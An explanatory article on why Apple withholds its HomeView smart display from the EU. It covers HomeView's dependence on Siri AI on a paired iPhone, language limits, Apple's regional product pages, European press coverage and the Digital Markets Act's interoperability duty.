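# Why Apple does not sell HomeView in the European Union

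## What is HomeView, and where is it sold?

Apple HomeView is a smart home display with a 7-inch touchscreen, a speaker and a voice assistant. It stands on a counter or hangs on a wall, and people use it to play music, make video calls and control lights, locks and heating. Apple announced it on 13 October 2026 and began selling it for $299 on 13 November in seven countries: Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

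None of the European Union's 27 member states is on that list. Apple says this is because Siri AI, the new version of its voice assistant, is unavailable on iPhones in the EU, which it blames on an EU competition law. The European Commission, which enforces the law, says the decision was Apple's alone. According to AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026), this is the first time the dispute has kept Apple hardware, and not only software, from EU buyers.

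### The device

Apple is new to smart displays, which Amazon and Google have sold for years. Its earlier home products were mainly the HomePod, a speaker without a display, and the Apple TV box. In *Apple HomeView ist ab heute erhältlich*, Schock (2026) refers German readers who want a smart display to Amazon's Echo Show or Google's Nest Hub.

HomeView comes in two versions. The tabletop model has a screen that tilts on a steel hinge attached to a domed speaker base. The wall-mounted model has the same screen and much the same features, and attaches to one of three mounts from Schneider Home. *Apple Unveils HomeView* (Voorhees, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that each version costs $299. The wall mount costs extra. Schock lists a mount with USB-C power at $59.95, one that connects to the mains at $79.95, and one powered through a network cable at $129.95. Apple's customers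 cannot get the network-cable mount until early 2027. Prices in Canada start at 429 Canadian dollars, according to *Apple Unveils HomeView Smart Display With Siri AI* (Vegvari, 2026). Apple has given no price in euros.

Many of the features Apple describes in its press release are also found on rival displays. HomeView plays music, shows family photos and makes calls over FaceTime, Apple's video calling service. It also works as a control panel for the house, with the thermostat, door lock, lights and front door camera's picture on one screen. The display shows a few large items when the viewer is across the room and more detail when they step closer.

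The more distinctive feature is face recognition. HomeView recognises up to six people and switches from a shared household screen to a personal one, with that person's messages, calendar and reminders. Schock reports that this personal content appears only when the person's paired device is nearby and they have recently unlocked it. Guests can still play music and look at shared albums. The display also depends on the iPhone for other functions, and this dependence connects it to a dispute about phones.

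### Siri AI and Apple Intelligence

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple has shipped on iPhones since 2011. Siri AI is a rebuilt version, which Apple (2026) introduced on 8 June. It can hold a conversation, look things up on the web and carry out tasks across several apps. It can also use information from a user's messages, calendar and apps, which Apple calls personal context. In one of Apple's examples, a user asks for a hotel confirmation number and Siri AI finds it in an old email.

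Apple released Siri AI on 14 September, according to its list of announcements. The company still labels it a beta (unfinished software that the public may use), including on HomeView.

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI features and models in its operating systems, and Siri AI runs on it. Some of the models run on the device, and others run on servers through a system named Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that nobody, including Apple, can access the personal data handled on those servers. Schock notes that the server features have daily limits and that Apple intends to charge for heavier use.

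Apple may not have built all of this alone. In its June release, the company credits its own "Apple Foundation Models", but the technology news site TNW wrote in July that Apple had licensed its frontier model, the most capable one, from a direct competitor in the smart home market. Holwerda (2026), in *Once again, Apple blatantly lies about the EU’s DMA*, says this technology is Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and accuses Apple of simply putting its own label on it. That accusation is polemical and doesn't fit well with the on-device models and server system that Apple describes. A licence for an underlying model would be compatible with both accounts. The supplier matters little for Europe, because Apple's complaint is about what rival assistants could access on an iPhone, not whose model Siri uses.

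### The EU law and Apple's footnote

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. It places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated for a specific service. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS, the iPhone's operating system. One duty is interoperability, which means that a gatekeeper must let rival products use the same device functions as its own products do.

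The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes EU legislation. It also enforces the DMA, so a company that wants to know whether a plan complies with it has to deal with the Commission first. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) presents the argument over Siri as the latest of several standoffs between Apple and the Commission.

That argument became public on the day Apple unveiled Siri AI. In a separate notice of 8 June, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said the DMA would keep the assistant off iPhones and iPads in the EU. The Apple Watch is also affected, because Siri AI on the watch requires a paired iPhone that has it. The delay did not apply to Macs or the Vision Pro headset.

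Four months later, Apple announced HomeView, with a footnote saying that it does not sell the product anywhere in the EU because Siri AI is "currently unavailable in iOS in the EU". Apple added that it is "working constructively with the EU" to find a way forward. Olma's *Welcome Apple HomeView* (2026) reproduced the footnote the same evening, and Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026) records that Apple used the same words when sales began on 13 November.

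Apple specifies iOS in the footnote because Siri AI is available in the EU on the Mac. Apple doesn't mention the DMA there. It ties the display to the phone, and the connection between the phone and the law appears in the June notice. Apple says "currently" but gives no date, and Charlton (2026) immediately noted the missing timeline in *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union*.

Apple withholds Siri AI from EU iPhones, citing the DMA, and withholds HomeView because those iPhones lack Siri AI. Both are Apple's decisions, though the two sides disagree about whether the law left it any real alternative. According to the summary accompanying The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026), EU rules block HomeView sales because the EU does not yet have Siri AI. Apple's footnote does not claim that any rule bans the display.

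### Could the language explain it?

Language may also explain the list of countries, and this possibility is worth considering because Apple has an obvious interest in blaming a missing product on a law it dislikes. Siri AI on HomeView works only in English so far. Apple promises it "in English to start" on its US product page, and Schock found no announcement of a German version. English is an official or everyday language in all seven launch countries, but not in most of the EU. Apple might well have skipped Germany and Italy this autumn whatever the Commission thought.

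Switzerland fits this explanation. It is not an EU member, so Apple's footnote does not cover it, and yet Apple does not sell HomeView there. The same goes for Japan, Brazil and South Korea. (China is a separate case: Apple offers no Siri AI there at all while it works through Chinese regulatory requirements.)

Japan also shows that the English-only limit is specific to HomeView, not general to Siri AI. On 26 October, Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to Siri AI in its 27.2 software updates. HomeView went on sale eighteen days later with the same software version number, but its Siri AI still worked only in English, and Apple did not sell the display in Japan.

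So language does real work in explaining the list. It fails on Ireland.

Language alone does not explain where Apple sells HomeView. Ireland is English-speaking, but it is one of the 27 countries named in Apple's June notice and does not get the device. The United Kingdom, which left the EU before the DMA took effect, got it on the first day. Market size is not a good explanation either, since HomeView is sold in New Zealand, which has about as many people as Ireland. Malta, where English is an official language, is also excluded, but it is weaker evidence because it has only about half a million inhabitants.

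Ireland is only one country, so its absence is weak evidence, and South Africa's absence weakens it further. South Africa has English as an official language and is outside the EU, but it is not on the list. Neither language nor the DMA explains that, so Apple must have considered other things too, perhaps the size of its business there or the cost of bringing a new product to market. Similar considerations could in principle have kept Ireland out.

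iPhone availability is a second check that does not depend on Ireland. Siri AI added French, Spanish and Portuguese, all national languages of EU countries, but Apple repeated in the same announcement that Siri AI remains unavailable on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU (quoted in Tsai, *Siri AI Adds Languages*, 2026). iPhone owners in France therefore still could not use the assistant, even though it supported French. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) points out the same contrast.

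Besides, users can choose the language of an Apple device whatever country they are in. Apple's only condition for Mac owners in the EU is that they set the machine to a language Siri AI supports, so a Dutch user who is happy to work in English can use Siri AI today. Apple could have sold HomeView in Amsterdam on the same terms, though the market would have been smaller than with a Dutch-speaking assistant.

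The dispute probably affected countries differently in November. Without it, Ireland would likely have had HomeView on the first day. France and Germany might still have had to wait, as Switzerland is waiting, until the display supported their languages. Apple's footnote applies to all 27 countries, but in most of them Siri AI's absence from the iPhone was not the only obstacle. If HomeView gets a German version and Apple then sells it in Zurich but not in Vienna, language will no longer be a possible reason why it is missing there.

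## Why does HomeView need Siri AI on the iPhone?

Apple says it won't sell HomeView in the EU because the iPhone lacks Siri AI there. This seems odd at first, because HomeView has Siri AI built in, and its A18, the chip from the iPhone 16, can run Apple Intelligence on the display itself.

HomeView gets its knowledge of a person from their iPhone. In Apple's press release, marketing chief Greg Joswiak describes Siri AI on the display as "drawing on personal context from your iPhone". HomeView also relies on that phone to confirm who is standing in front of the display.

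### One question, step by step

Suppose Anna is cooking and asks HomeView when her mother's flight lands. Her mother sent her the flight number in a message last week. Anna doesn't mention the number or the airline, so Siri AI has to find the message.

HomeView first identifies Anna by her voice or face. Rechsteiner (2026) points out in *HomeView, Apple TV 4K und HomePod mini 2* that its camera has no depth sensor, unlike the cameras behind Face ID, the iPhone's face-unlocking system. A depth sensor helps a device tell a real face from a photograph, so a face match without one is weaker evidence that Anna is there. Apple doesn't treat that match alone as enough to show her messages.

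This part of the process happens on the display. The A18 handles camera and microphone data in sealed-off areas of the chip that Apple calls Secure Exclaves. Apple promises that the operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot look inside them. *Apple Explains How HomeView Protects Camera and Microphone Data* (Levytam, 2026) reports that they protect both face and voice recognition.

Next, HomeView looks for Anna's iPhone or iPad. The device must support Apple Intelligence and be on the home Wi-Fi. Anna must have registered it with the display, switched on Siri AI, and unlocked the device recently. Apple representatives explained this arrangement to John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball. According to Blake (2026), in *Apple’s New HomeView Needs an iPhone 15 Pro or Newer*, Gruber describes the phone as a second factor. A second factor is an extra proof of identity, like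 the code a bank texts to a customer who has already typed a password.

Siri AI uses Anna's personal context only after that. It finds the message, takes the flight number from it, looks up the arrival time and answers her. Charlton (2026) reports in *HomeView Needs an iPhone or iPad for Some AI Features* that such requests also require the phone to have the latest software and a Siri language that Apple supports.

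If the phone is missing, Anna can still find the flight number herself and ask when that flight lands. Siri AI on the display should be able to answer that for anyone in the room, because it is a general question. But she can no longer say "my mother's flight" and expect the assistant to identify the flight.

In Dublin, the process would fail at Anna's iPhone because Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on it there. The phone wouldn't qualify even if it were new, unlocked and on the right network.

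Rechsteiner writes that if Anna's iPhone drops off the Wi-Fi, her personal information can stay on the screen as long as the phone was recently on the network and recently unlocked, has a mobile connection and is in the same place. Apple is stricter about attempts to fool the recognition. After three attempts, HomeView prompts the user to unlock their iPhone, and Apple is developing a lockout with waits of up to eight hours, according to Blake (2026) in *Apple HomeView Anti-Spoofing Lockout Explained*.

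### Does the phone really need Siri AI?

The iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max, and every iPhone 16 and later model qualify. The ordinary iPhone 15 doesn't, and an Apple Watch can't be used instead. Each person needs their own qualifying device, so in a British family where one parent has an iPhone 17 and everybody else has an iPhone 14, HomeView recognises only that parent.

Part of Apple's reasoning is that a home is fairly safe, so a display there can use a lighter identity check than a phone, which a stranger might pick up. Steele (2026), in *Why Apple's HomeView relies so heavily on your iPhone*, attributes the dependence on the iPhone to Apple's wish to make the display both personal and communal. That makes sense. Six people can share one screen without typing passwords into it because each already carries a device that recognizes them.

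But the phone does two jobs here, and they have different requirements. One is to supply personal context, which plausibly requires Siri AI on the phone, since the information comes from the phone and something has to search Anna's messages and apps for it.

The other job is to confirm that Anna is at home, and it's much less clear why that should require Siri AI. An iPhone 14 can also detect whether its owner unlocked it recently and which Wi-Fi network it is on. Even with the old Siri, Apple's HomePod speakers could read out messages and reminders through an iPhone on the same network, and they have recognised household members by voice since 2019. Apple could presumably have let HomeView show Anna her calendar under similar conditions and required Siri AI only for questions like the one about the flight.

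HomeView recognises only people who have Siri AI on their phones. Apple designed both the display and the phone and set this rule itself, though it may have good engineering reasons for it. Because Siri AI is missing in Europe, HomeView couldn't tell its owners apart there.

### Setup and apps

HomeView also depends on the iPhone in ways that have less to do with Siri. Thesis9 notes that setting up the display and adding users both require a compatible iPhone or iPad. A household with only Android phones therefore can't use HomeView.

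Most third-party apps also come from the phone. HomeView has 15 built-in Apple apps, including Messages, Calendar, Music, Home and Safari, but no App Store. It shows other apps through the framework behind CarPlay, Apple's system for showing iPhone apps on a car's screen. A user who has Spotify or Audible on their iPhone should find it on HomeView after setup. Rechsteiner reports that existing CarPlay audio and video apps need no changes, but their developers need a permission that Apple grants case by case.

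Some of Apple's own apps, including Apple TV and Audiobooks, also work this way. Apple says they "require a paired and compatible iPhone nearby", so they are unavailable when the phone is out of the house. Netflix, YouTube and Disney+ had no CarPlay video apps when Rechsteiner wrote in October, and people who wanted to watch them on HomeView had to use Safari.

"Compatible" may not mean the same thing in each of these conditions. For recognition, it clearly means a phone with Siri AI, but for apps it might only mean an iPhone with recent software. CarPlay works on EU iPhones that have no Siri AI, so there is no obvious technical obstacle to Spotify appearing on a HomeView in Paris. The meaning matters a great deal for setup, because buyers can't use a display they can't set up.

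### What works without such a phone

People without an Apple Intelligence phone can still use quite a lot of HomeView's features, at least in a home where it is already running. Apple promises that they will benefit from Siri AI's general knowledge, conversational ability and better music suggestions. Guests can play music, look at shared albums, control smart home accessories, check the weather and set timers. They can also stream audio to the display from their own Apple device over AirPlay, Apple's wireless streaming system.

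HomeView also works in the background as a hub for the house, regardless of who is in front of the screen. Apple's page for the Home app lists it among the devices that let people check on their home while away and automate things such as lighting.

AppleInsider's *No biometrics are needed for HomeView to show a user's personal data* (2026) stresses, however, that HomeView relies on the user's other Apple devices for its personal functions. The table groups the main functions by what they require from the phone.

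| Function | Does it need Siri AI on an iPhone or iPad? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General questions and conversation with Siri AI | No | Apple |
| Playing music, music suggestions, shared photo albums | No | Apple, Rechsteiner |
| Timers and weather | No | Rechsteiner |
| Controlling lights, locks and heating | No | Rechsteiner |
| Recognising a person by face or voice | Yes | Blake |
| A person's own messages, calendar and reminders | Yes | Rechsteiner |
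| Questions that use personal context, such as "When does my mother's flight land?" | Yes | Charlton |
| Siri AI carrying out tasks across a person's apps | Yes | Apple |
| Spotify, Apple TV and other apps from the phone | Needs a compatible iPhone nearby; a Siri AI requirement is not clear | Rechsteiner |
| Setting up HomeView and adding users | Needs a compatible iPhone or iPad; a Siri AI requirement is not clear | Thesis9 |

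### Footnote 10

Olma read footnote 10 in Apple's small print on the day of the announcement and wrote on iPhoneBlog that the display doesn't work at all without Apple Intelligence and Siri AI. If that were right, Apple could not have sold even a reduced version in Europe.

This claim is hard to reconcile with Apple's own release, which describes what HomeView does for people who have no such phone. The disagreement seems to come from the Daring Fireball post that Olma links to for the footnote. Blake reports on the same post but takes a narrower requirement from it, that without a suitable phone HomeView won't recognise a person. Neither writer quotes the footnote word for word, but Blake includes what Apple's representatives told Gruber, and their explanation was about recognition. Charlton likewise writes that "several features" depend on the phone, which suggests that the whole device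 does not.

So Olma's reading is probably too strong, but it might still hold in homes where nobody has Siri AI on their phone, which currently includes every EU home that relies on local iPhones. Apple's promise covers people without an Apple Intelligence phone, but such a person could be a guest, or a teenager whose parents have newer iPhones. The promise therefore doesn't guarantee that HomeView works when no one in the home has Siri AI on their phone. If Apple requires Siri AI for setup, nobody in such a home could set up the display.

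Blake's account is some evidence against this. It says HomeView won't recognise a family with no recent iPhones, which suggests that the display otherwise works for them. Blake inferred this on the day of the announcement, a month before HomeView reached customers, and did not test it. Still, such a family probably gets a HomeView that treats everyone as a guest.

### Imported displays

An imported HomeView would test this, and German shops quickly noticed the demand. Nine days after sales began, *Umweg-Kracher 📦 Apple HomeView per Import aus London* (Schock, 2026) reported the retailer tink's claim that a display bought in London for £299 also works with a German Apple account.

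This is weak evidence. The article is an advertisement, with a link that can earn the site a commission. The claim is also about an account, not an iPhone in Germany without Siri AI, and the word "works" is vague. The functions mentioned in the advertisement are door status, cameras, heating and scenes (preset combinations of smart home settings). These are household functions, and none requires HomeView to know who is looking at it.

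Under Apple's stated conditions, an imported HomeView should not recognise an owner whose only devices are an EU iPhone and iPad, so it shouldn't show them their messages or answer Anna's question about the flight. If the advertisement's claim is true, the buyer gets roughly what the "No" rows of the table describe. Thesis9 advises against importing one because the main features may not work and the warranty position is unclear.

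Language is another drawback. Peterson (2026), in *Apple HomeView's Siri AI is English-only*, reports that the device language and the Siri language must match. A family in Munich that wanted Siri AI would have to set the whole display to English, including the on-screen text.

HomeView has its own operating system, which Digital Trends identifies as HomeView Software 27.2, but this doesn't remove the need for Siri AI on the iPhone. It isn't clear from the separate name how much code the system shares with iOS. Either way, Siri AI is missing from the iPhone in the EU, and importing a display from Britain doesn't change that.

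### Could Apple have sold a reduced HomeView?

In a sense, Apple already sells a reduced HomeView, and an EU version could have been much the same product. A British couple with two iPhone 14s can buy a HomeView for £299. On the likelier reading of the setup rules, it will play their music, run their heating and answer general questions without identifying which of them is speaking. Apple tells people in their position that they will benefit from Siri AI anyway.

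Apple could perhaps have kept Siri AI on the display for general questions, since it offers the assistant on Macs in the EU. If Siri AI later came to EU iPhones, a software update could have turned on the remaining features. Apple similarly sold the iPhone 16 in the EU for about six months before Apple Intelligence arrived on iPhones there.

The comparison with the iPhone has limits because HomeView depends more on Siri AI. An iPhone without Siri AI is still a phone, a camera and a way to run apps. Without recognition and personal context, HomeView would be a speaker with a screen and smart home controls, lacking the features that set it apart in a market where Amazon and Google have years of experience.

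The British couple can also solve the problem by buying newer iPhones, after which HomeView will start to recognise them. A couple in Lyon could not, because no iPhone on sale there would make this work, and Apple could give no date for when that would change. To sell the display there, Apple would have had to explain all this on the box, probably in French, and the assistant speaks only English on this device.

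Olma thinks Apple chose correctly and would rather have no HomeView than a heavily cut-down one. Olma also calls the outcome "by design" and describes Apple's software architecture as a sales ban on its own hardware. These views can both hold, because it can be reasonable for a company to hold back a poor version of a product even when its own design made that version poor.

HomeView's reliance on a Siri AI phone rules out the version Apple advertises, but not necessarily a reduced one, so Blake goes a little too far in concluding that it "effectively rules out" an EU launch for now. The main technical uncertainty for a reduced version is setup, and Apple writes the setup rules. It could have let an EU iPhone without Siri AI set up the display and perhaps confirm its owner's identity. The identity check would have restored personal calendars and reminders, leaving only Siri AI requests unavailable.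 A closer link between the two devices might have raised a separate legal question, because makers of rival displays could have asked for the same access to the iPhone. Apple doesn't mention that problem in its footnote.

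## What did Apple sell and advertise in Europe instead?

Apple announced two other home devices on the same day as HomeView, and people in the EU can buy both. HomePod mini 2 is a small speaker with Siri that costs 169 euros in Germany. The new Apple TV 4K is a box that connects to a television and runs streaming apps.

Apple advertises the speaker with Siri AI in the United States, much as it does HomeView, but with plain Siri in Ireland. Apple was therefore willing to sell Europeans the speaker without the new assistant, but not HomeView.

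### The speaker and the TV box

In the US, the speaker costs $149 and the Apple TV costs $299, the same as HomeView, according to MacRumors' *Welcome Home* (2026). The speaker has a faster chip than its predecessor and comes in new colours. The Apple TV has more storage, faster Wi-Fi, an A19 chip and microphones for Siri, so people can presumably talk to it without picking up the remote.

Germans don't seem to get a discount for the missing assistant. The German price includes 19% value added tax, while US prices leave out sales tax. Without the tax, the speaker costs about 142 euros, which is more than the US price of $149 unless the euro falls below about $1.05.

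Apple also promotes the two devices as a set. Its US press release, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple reveals HomePod mini 2 with support for Siri AI* (2026), describes a surround sound system of four speakers and an Apple TV. The system detects each speaker's position in the room and adjusts its timing and volume. Nothing in that description depends on Siri AI, and Apple's Irish page for the speaker also lists surround sound with the Apple TV.

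The speaker also has some of HomeView's functions. Apple presents it to Irish customers as a smart home hub that lets them control accessories by voice and can analyse video from their security cameras. But it has no touchscreen and can't show each family member their own calendar.

### Siri in Ireland and Siri AI in the US

Apple's web pages for HomePod mini 2 are nearly the same from country to country. They begin with the sound, under the heading "Built to sound bigger", then cover the smart home and privacy. They differ mainly in the section about the assistant.

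On its US page, as it stood on 5 December, Apple introduced this part with "Meet Siri AI" and promised "a powerful AI assistant right at the center of your home". Further down, it added the condition "Coming in a future software update." The heading on the Irish page of 21 November was just "Siri", followed by "Your intelligent assistant."

The sample requests also differ. An American can ask what time Mom said she was coming over, which requires the assistant to find what Mom wrote, as with Anna's question about her mother's flight. The Irish examples are playing pop hits in the bedroom, estimating the journey to the airport and texting Megan. These are ordinary voice assistant tasks, and none requires searching old messages.

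| Country | Date of the page | How Apple introduces the assistant | A sample request | Is HomeView on sale there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 December 2026 | "Meet Siri AI" | "what time did Mom say she was coming over?" | Yes |
| New Zealand | 18 November 2026 | "Meet Siri AI" | "what time did Mum say she was coming over?" | Yes |
| Ireland | 21 November 2026 | "Siri", "Your intelligent assistant" | "how long would it take me to get to the airport?" | No |
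| Malaysia | 24 November 2026 | "Siri", "Your intelligent assistant" | "how long would it take me to get to the airport?" | No |

Apple already had the Siri AI text in New Zealand three days before the date of the Irish page, so it was probably not just updating its pages one after another.

In Ireland, Apple advertises the older Siri in place of the new assistant. It tells customers that they can use Siri from any room with a speaker and play audio from apps on their iPhone. Apple didn't need a new main selling point, because the US page also leads with sound. Apple would have found this harder with HomeView, which it had built around the new assistant.

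On the Irish page, Apple's label for a picture of the pink speaker still mentioned a "multi-coloured Siri AI glow". Such labels are mainly for screen readers, software that reads web pages aloud to blind people, so most visitors would never notice it. Apple probably reused the picture and its label from another country's page.

In Australia, where HomeView is on sale, Apple advertised Siri AI more broadly. On its page for TV and home products, it promoted the assistant with the words "More personal. More powerful." and offered customers help setting up a new HomeView.

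Apple's US and Bulgarian news pages also differed. The US list includes the start of HomeView sales on 13 November. As of 23 November, Apple's *Archive* of news for Bulgaria, where people couldn't buy HomeView, had nothing between an item about games on 10 November and one about podcasts on 17 November.

### Does Siri AI work on these devices in the EU?

Siri AI doesn't work on HomePod mini 2 in the EU, but as of early December it didn't work on the speaker in the US either, and Apple was still promising it for a future update. MacRumors' *Apple Says HomePod Mini 2 Won't Support Siri AI Right Away* (2026) had warned buyers on the day of the announcement not to expect it when sales began on 30 October.

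For now, Apple's speakers have much the same assistant in Dublin as in Boston, but Apple has promised American buyers a better one.

Apple says that update will let the speaker recognise up to six people by voice and connect to each person's phone or tablet. Siri AI could then find a song that a friend recommended in a text, or take a recipe from an email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. Each person needs an iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence to use these features. People without one will get the same general benefits that Apple promises on HomeView, "once Siri AI is enabled" on the speaker. Apple again does not say whether anyone can enable Siri AI in a home where no phone has it.

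Apple's one-line summary of its June notice leaves unclear whether the update will reach the EU. Apple mentions only iOS 27 and iPadOS 27, its phone and tablet systems, and not the software on speakers or TV boxes.

The speaker falls somewhere between the Mac, which has Siri AI in the EU, and the Apple Watch, which doesn't. Its personal features rely on a phone, as the watch does, but its general features don't. Apple could plausibly give EU owners only the general features.

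The phrase "with Apple Intelligence" is also unclear. A recent iPhone in the EU has Apple Intelligence but not Siri AI, so read literally, Apple's condition for the speaker would include that phone. Apple probably doesn't mean this, because Siri AI on the speaker would have to search the phone for personal information, and in the EU the phone has no Siri AI to do the search.

It is even less clear whether the new Apple TV will get Siri AI in the EU. MacRumors mentions microphones for Siri, not Siri AI. In a June summary of its new software, four months before the new model, Apple linked Siri AI to five operating systems, none of them the Apple TV's. The processor is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the Apple TV's A19 is newer than the A18 in HomeView. But EU buyers still can't be sure they will get Siri AI, so they would be wise not to buy the Apple TV for it.

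If the speaker's update lets people in the EU use Siri AI for general questions, Apple will be offering them roughly the reduced service that it chose not to offer on HomeView. It would then be harder to argue that such a service isn't worth selling. If Apple holds the update back in the EU, the speaker will do less there than the same model does in the US.

### Why the speaker and not the display?

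Apple sells HomePod mini 2 in the EU even though iPhones there lack Siri AI. Apple's footnote about HomeView gives that lack as the reason for not selling the display there, so something about the display must make the lack matter more.

Apple probably treated the two products differently because the speaker already works without Siri AI. Apple released the speaker with the older Siri, even in the US, so it didn't have to make a separate version for Europe. HomeView launched with Siri AI, so an EU version would have differed from the one sold in London, and Apple would have had to build, test and explain it. This is an inference from how Apple released the two products, and Apple's footnote doesn't give this reason.

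The older Siri can also read out messages and notes through an iPhone, and Apple offers this to Irish customers on the new speaker. A display would need more care, since the whole family can see the screen.

### What the different pages say about Apple's motives

The Malaysian page makes it less certain that Apple took Siri AI off the Irish page because of the DMA. Malaysia is outside the EU, so the DMA doesn't apply there, but Apple used the same plain Siri text as in Ireland, apart from small changes such as Noella for Megan.

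Apple may be promising Siri AI on the speaker only where it also sells HomeView. That would fit all four countries in the table, but with only four, the match could be a coincidence. The language of the page doesn't explain the difference between countries, because Apple's Malaysian page is in English. Population doesn't explain it either, because Malaysia has several times as many people as New Zealand.

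The pages also differ in ways unrelated to this dispute. American owners can wake the speaker by saying just "Siri", while owners in New Zealand, Ireland and Malaysia have to say "Hey Siri". New Zealand's page includes the Siri AI text despite this difference.

The dispute is still probably the main reason Apple uses the plainer text in Ireland. Irish customers' phones don't have the assistant that would answer a question like "What time is my mother coming over?", so Apple could hardly advertise that feature to them. But the Malaysian page shows that Apple uses the plainer text for other reasons too, so the text alone isn't evidence of an EU restriction.

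Apple also has reason to be careful about advertising Siri before it is ready. In March 2025 it postponed a more personal version of Siri and withdrew an advertisement that showed it. Apple would have taken a similar risk by promising Siri AI to Irish buyers without a date or an agreement with the Commission, so on this view the Irish page is simply accurate.

The Irish page gives little support to a less friendly explanation, that Apple wants European customers to feel the loss and blame the law. In the Siri section, where disappointed customers would be most likely to look, Apple doesn't mention the DMA or tell them that Americans will get something better. A company trying to turn its customers against the law would probably have used that space. But Apple did make its case in press releases, and journalists passed it on to the same customers, so the product pages can't show which motive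 mattered more.

### Before the launch

Some German journalists expected Germany to miss out even before Apple had announced anything. On 11 October, Schwuchow (2026) wrote on the technology site Mobiflip, in *Apple HomeView: Das ist der große Neustart für Smart Home*, that the display would probably not come to Germany. He cited the still unclear position of Siri AI there and the fact that the week's invitations had gone only to English-language media.

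Schwuchow drew on reporting by Mark Gurman, Bloomberg's Apple correspondent, and much of the forecast proved correct. HomeView went on sale in mid-November without an App Store, and Apple did not release it in Germany. Schwuchow wrongly expected it to have an A20 chip.

It's not clear what the invitations were for. MacRumors noted that Apple held no event on 13 October, so they may have been for private briefings. If Schwuchow was right about who received them, Apple planned the launch for an English-speaking audience. That could be because Siri AI on HomeView works only in English, but it could equally be because Apple had no reason to brief German journalists about a display it wouldn't sell in Germany. Knowing whether Irish journalists were invited would help decide between the two, but Schwuchow doesn't mention them.

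### How the European press reacted

For many European writers, the main news on 13 October was that their readers couldn't buy HomeView. On the German site ifun, Chris (2026) called this "Der große Haken für uns" (the big catch for us) in *Apple startet HomeView, aber nicht in Europa*. The article had 88 comments when the page was saved, so readers evidently cared.

The headlines differed on who was responsible. In Hungary, *Kizárják az EU-ból az Apple legújabb csodakütyüjét, hiába várta, nem veheti meg* (Gábor, 2026) told readers of the news site Index that they had waited in vain for Apple's latest wonder gadget. The headline's opening words mean roughly "they are shutting it out of the EU" but don't specify who "they" are, so a Hungarian reader could easily take them to be regulators.

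Softonic's Spanish edition was more direct, with the headline *Apple lanza HomeView pero deja fuera a Europa* ("Apple launches HomeView but leaves Europe out"). In Germany, La Rocco blamed neither Apple nor the EU in *Smart-Home-Zentrale* and gave Siri AI as the cause, which is closest to Apple's own footnote. The Straits Times, based in Singapore, where HomeView is sold, attributed the block to EU rules in its summary. A reader who saw only one of these headlines or summaries could blame Apple, the EU or Siri AI.

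La Rocco also quoted Apple's footnote in German. In the English version, Apple is working with the EU "in an attempt to find a path forward", while in the German it is doing so "um eine Lösung zu finden" (to find a solution). The German sounds a little more hopeful because it leaves out "attempt". It is unclear whether Apple or La Rocco translated it.

Several of these writers also used "Europe" when they meant the EU, although HomeView is on sale in the United Kingdom. The difference has no practical effect for a reader in Madrid or Munich, but the wording hides that Apple based its restriction on a legal territory.

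Olma was unusual in defending Apple's choice, beginning with "Richtig so!" (quite right) and preferring no HomeView to a cut-down one. That preference is reasonable for someone who wants the full product and can wait for it. Someone who mainly wants a screen for lights and music might well choose differently, but Apple didn't give Europeans that option. It did let them decide whether to buy the speaker with the older Siri.

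## What does EU law require of Apple's assistant?

Apple's complaint about the DMA mostly concerns the interoperability duty in Article 6(7). The duty applies only to services for which the Commission has designated Apple, which is why Siri AI is available on some Apple devices in the EU and not on others.

### How iOS and iPadOS came under the law

Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a company becomes a gatekeeper for particular "core platform services", which can include operating systems, web browsers and virtual assistants.

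To meet the law's size thresholds, a company must have either a yearly EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros for three years or a market value of at least 75 billion euros, and it must offer the service in at least three member states. The service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, also for three years. A company that meets these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, but it can argue that the service isn't an important gateway between businesses and customers.

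Apple notified the Commission of four services on 3 July 2023: the App Store, iOS, the Safari browser and the messaging service iMessage. On 5 September 2023 the Commission designated Apple a gatekeeper for the App Store, iOS and Safari (General Court, 2026). Gatekeepers have six months to comply, so Apple's duties for the iPhone began on 7 March 2024. Apple had argued against including iMessage, and the Commission decided in February 2024 to leave it out (General Court, 2026).

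The Commission can also designate a service that falls below the thresholds. It added iPadOS on 29 April 2024.

The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists only the App Store, iOS, Safari and iPadOS as Apple services designated under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Siri is not designated, although virtual assistants can be. The DMA applies to Siri AI through iOS, because the assistant is an Apple service that uses functions iOS controls.

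### Article 6(7), clause by clause

The duty benefits "providers of services and providers of hardware", so app developers and companies that make watches or smart displays can rely on it. Apple must provide the access free of charge.

Interoperability must also be "effective", so rivals' access has to work in practice. If Siri AI found a message in one second and a rival took half a minute because Apple had given it a slower route, Apple would have trouble calling the rival's access effective.

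Rivals can ask Apple for "the same hardware and software features" that are available to its own services or hardware. There is no fixed list, so the extent of Apple's duty depends on its own products. The more Siri AI can do on an iPhone, the more Apple has to open up to rivals. If Apple doesn't offer Siri AI there, rivals have no Siri AI functions to match, so withholding the assistant is one way to comply with the law.

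Apple can't easily avoid the duty by moving functions out of iOS. For services offered together with a core platform service, the paragraph also covers features outside the operating system.

The last part, the integrity clause, allows Apple to take measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system or its features. The measures must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and Apple has to justify them.

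Much of the legal argument is about what "integrity" covers. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes the Commission's reasoning in a 2025 decision about the iPhone. The Commission distinguished integrity from security and privacy, and concluded that legislators had considered and rejected cyber security and data protection as justifications. It also held that Apple can't refuse access merely because it doesn't trust other companies, since nobody outside Apple can verify that judgment.

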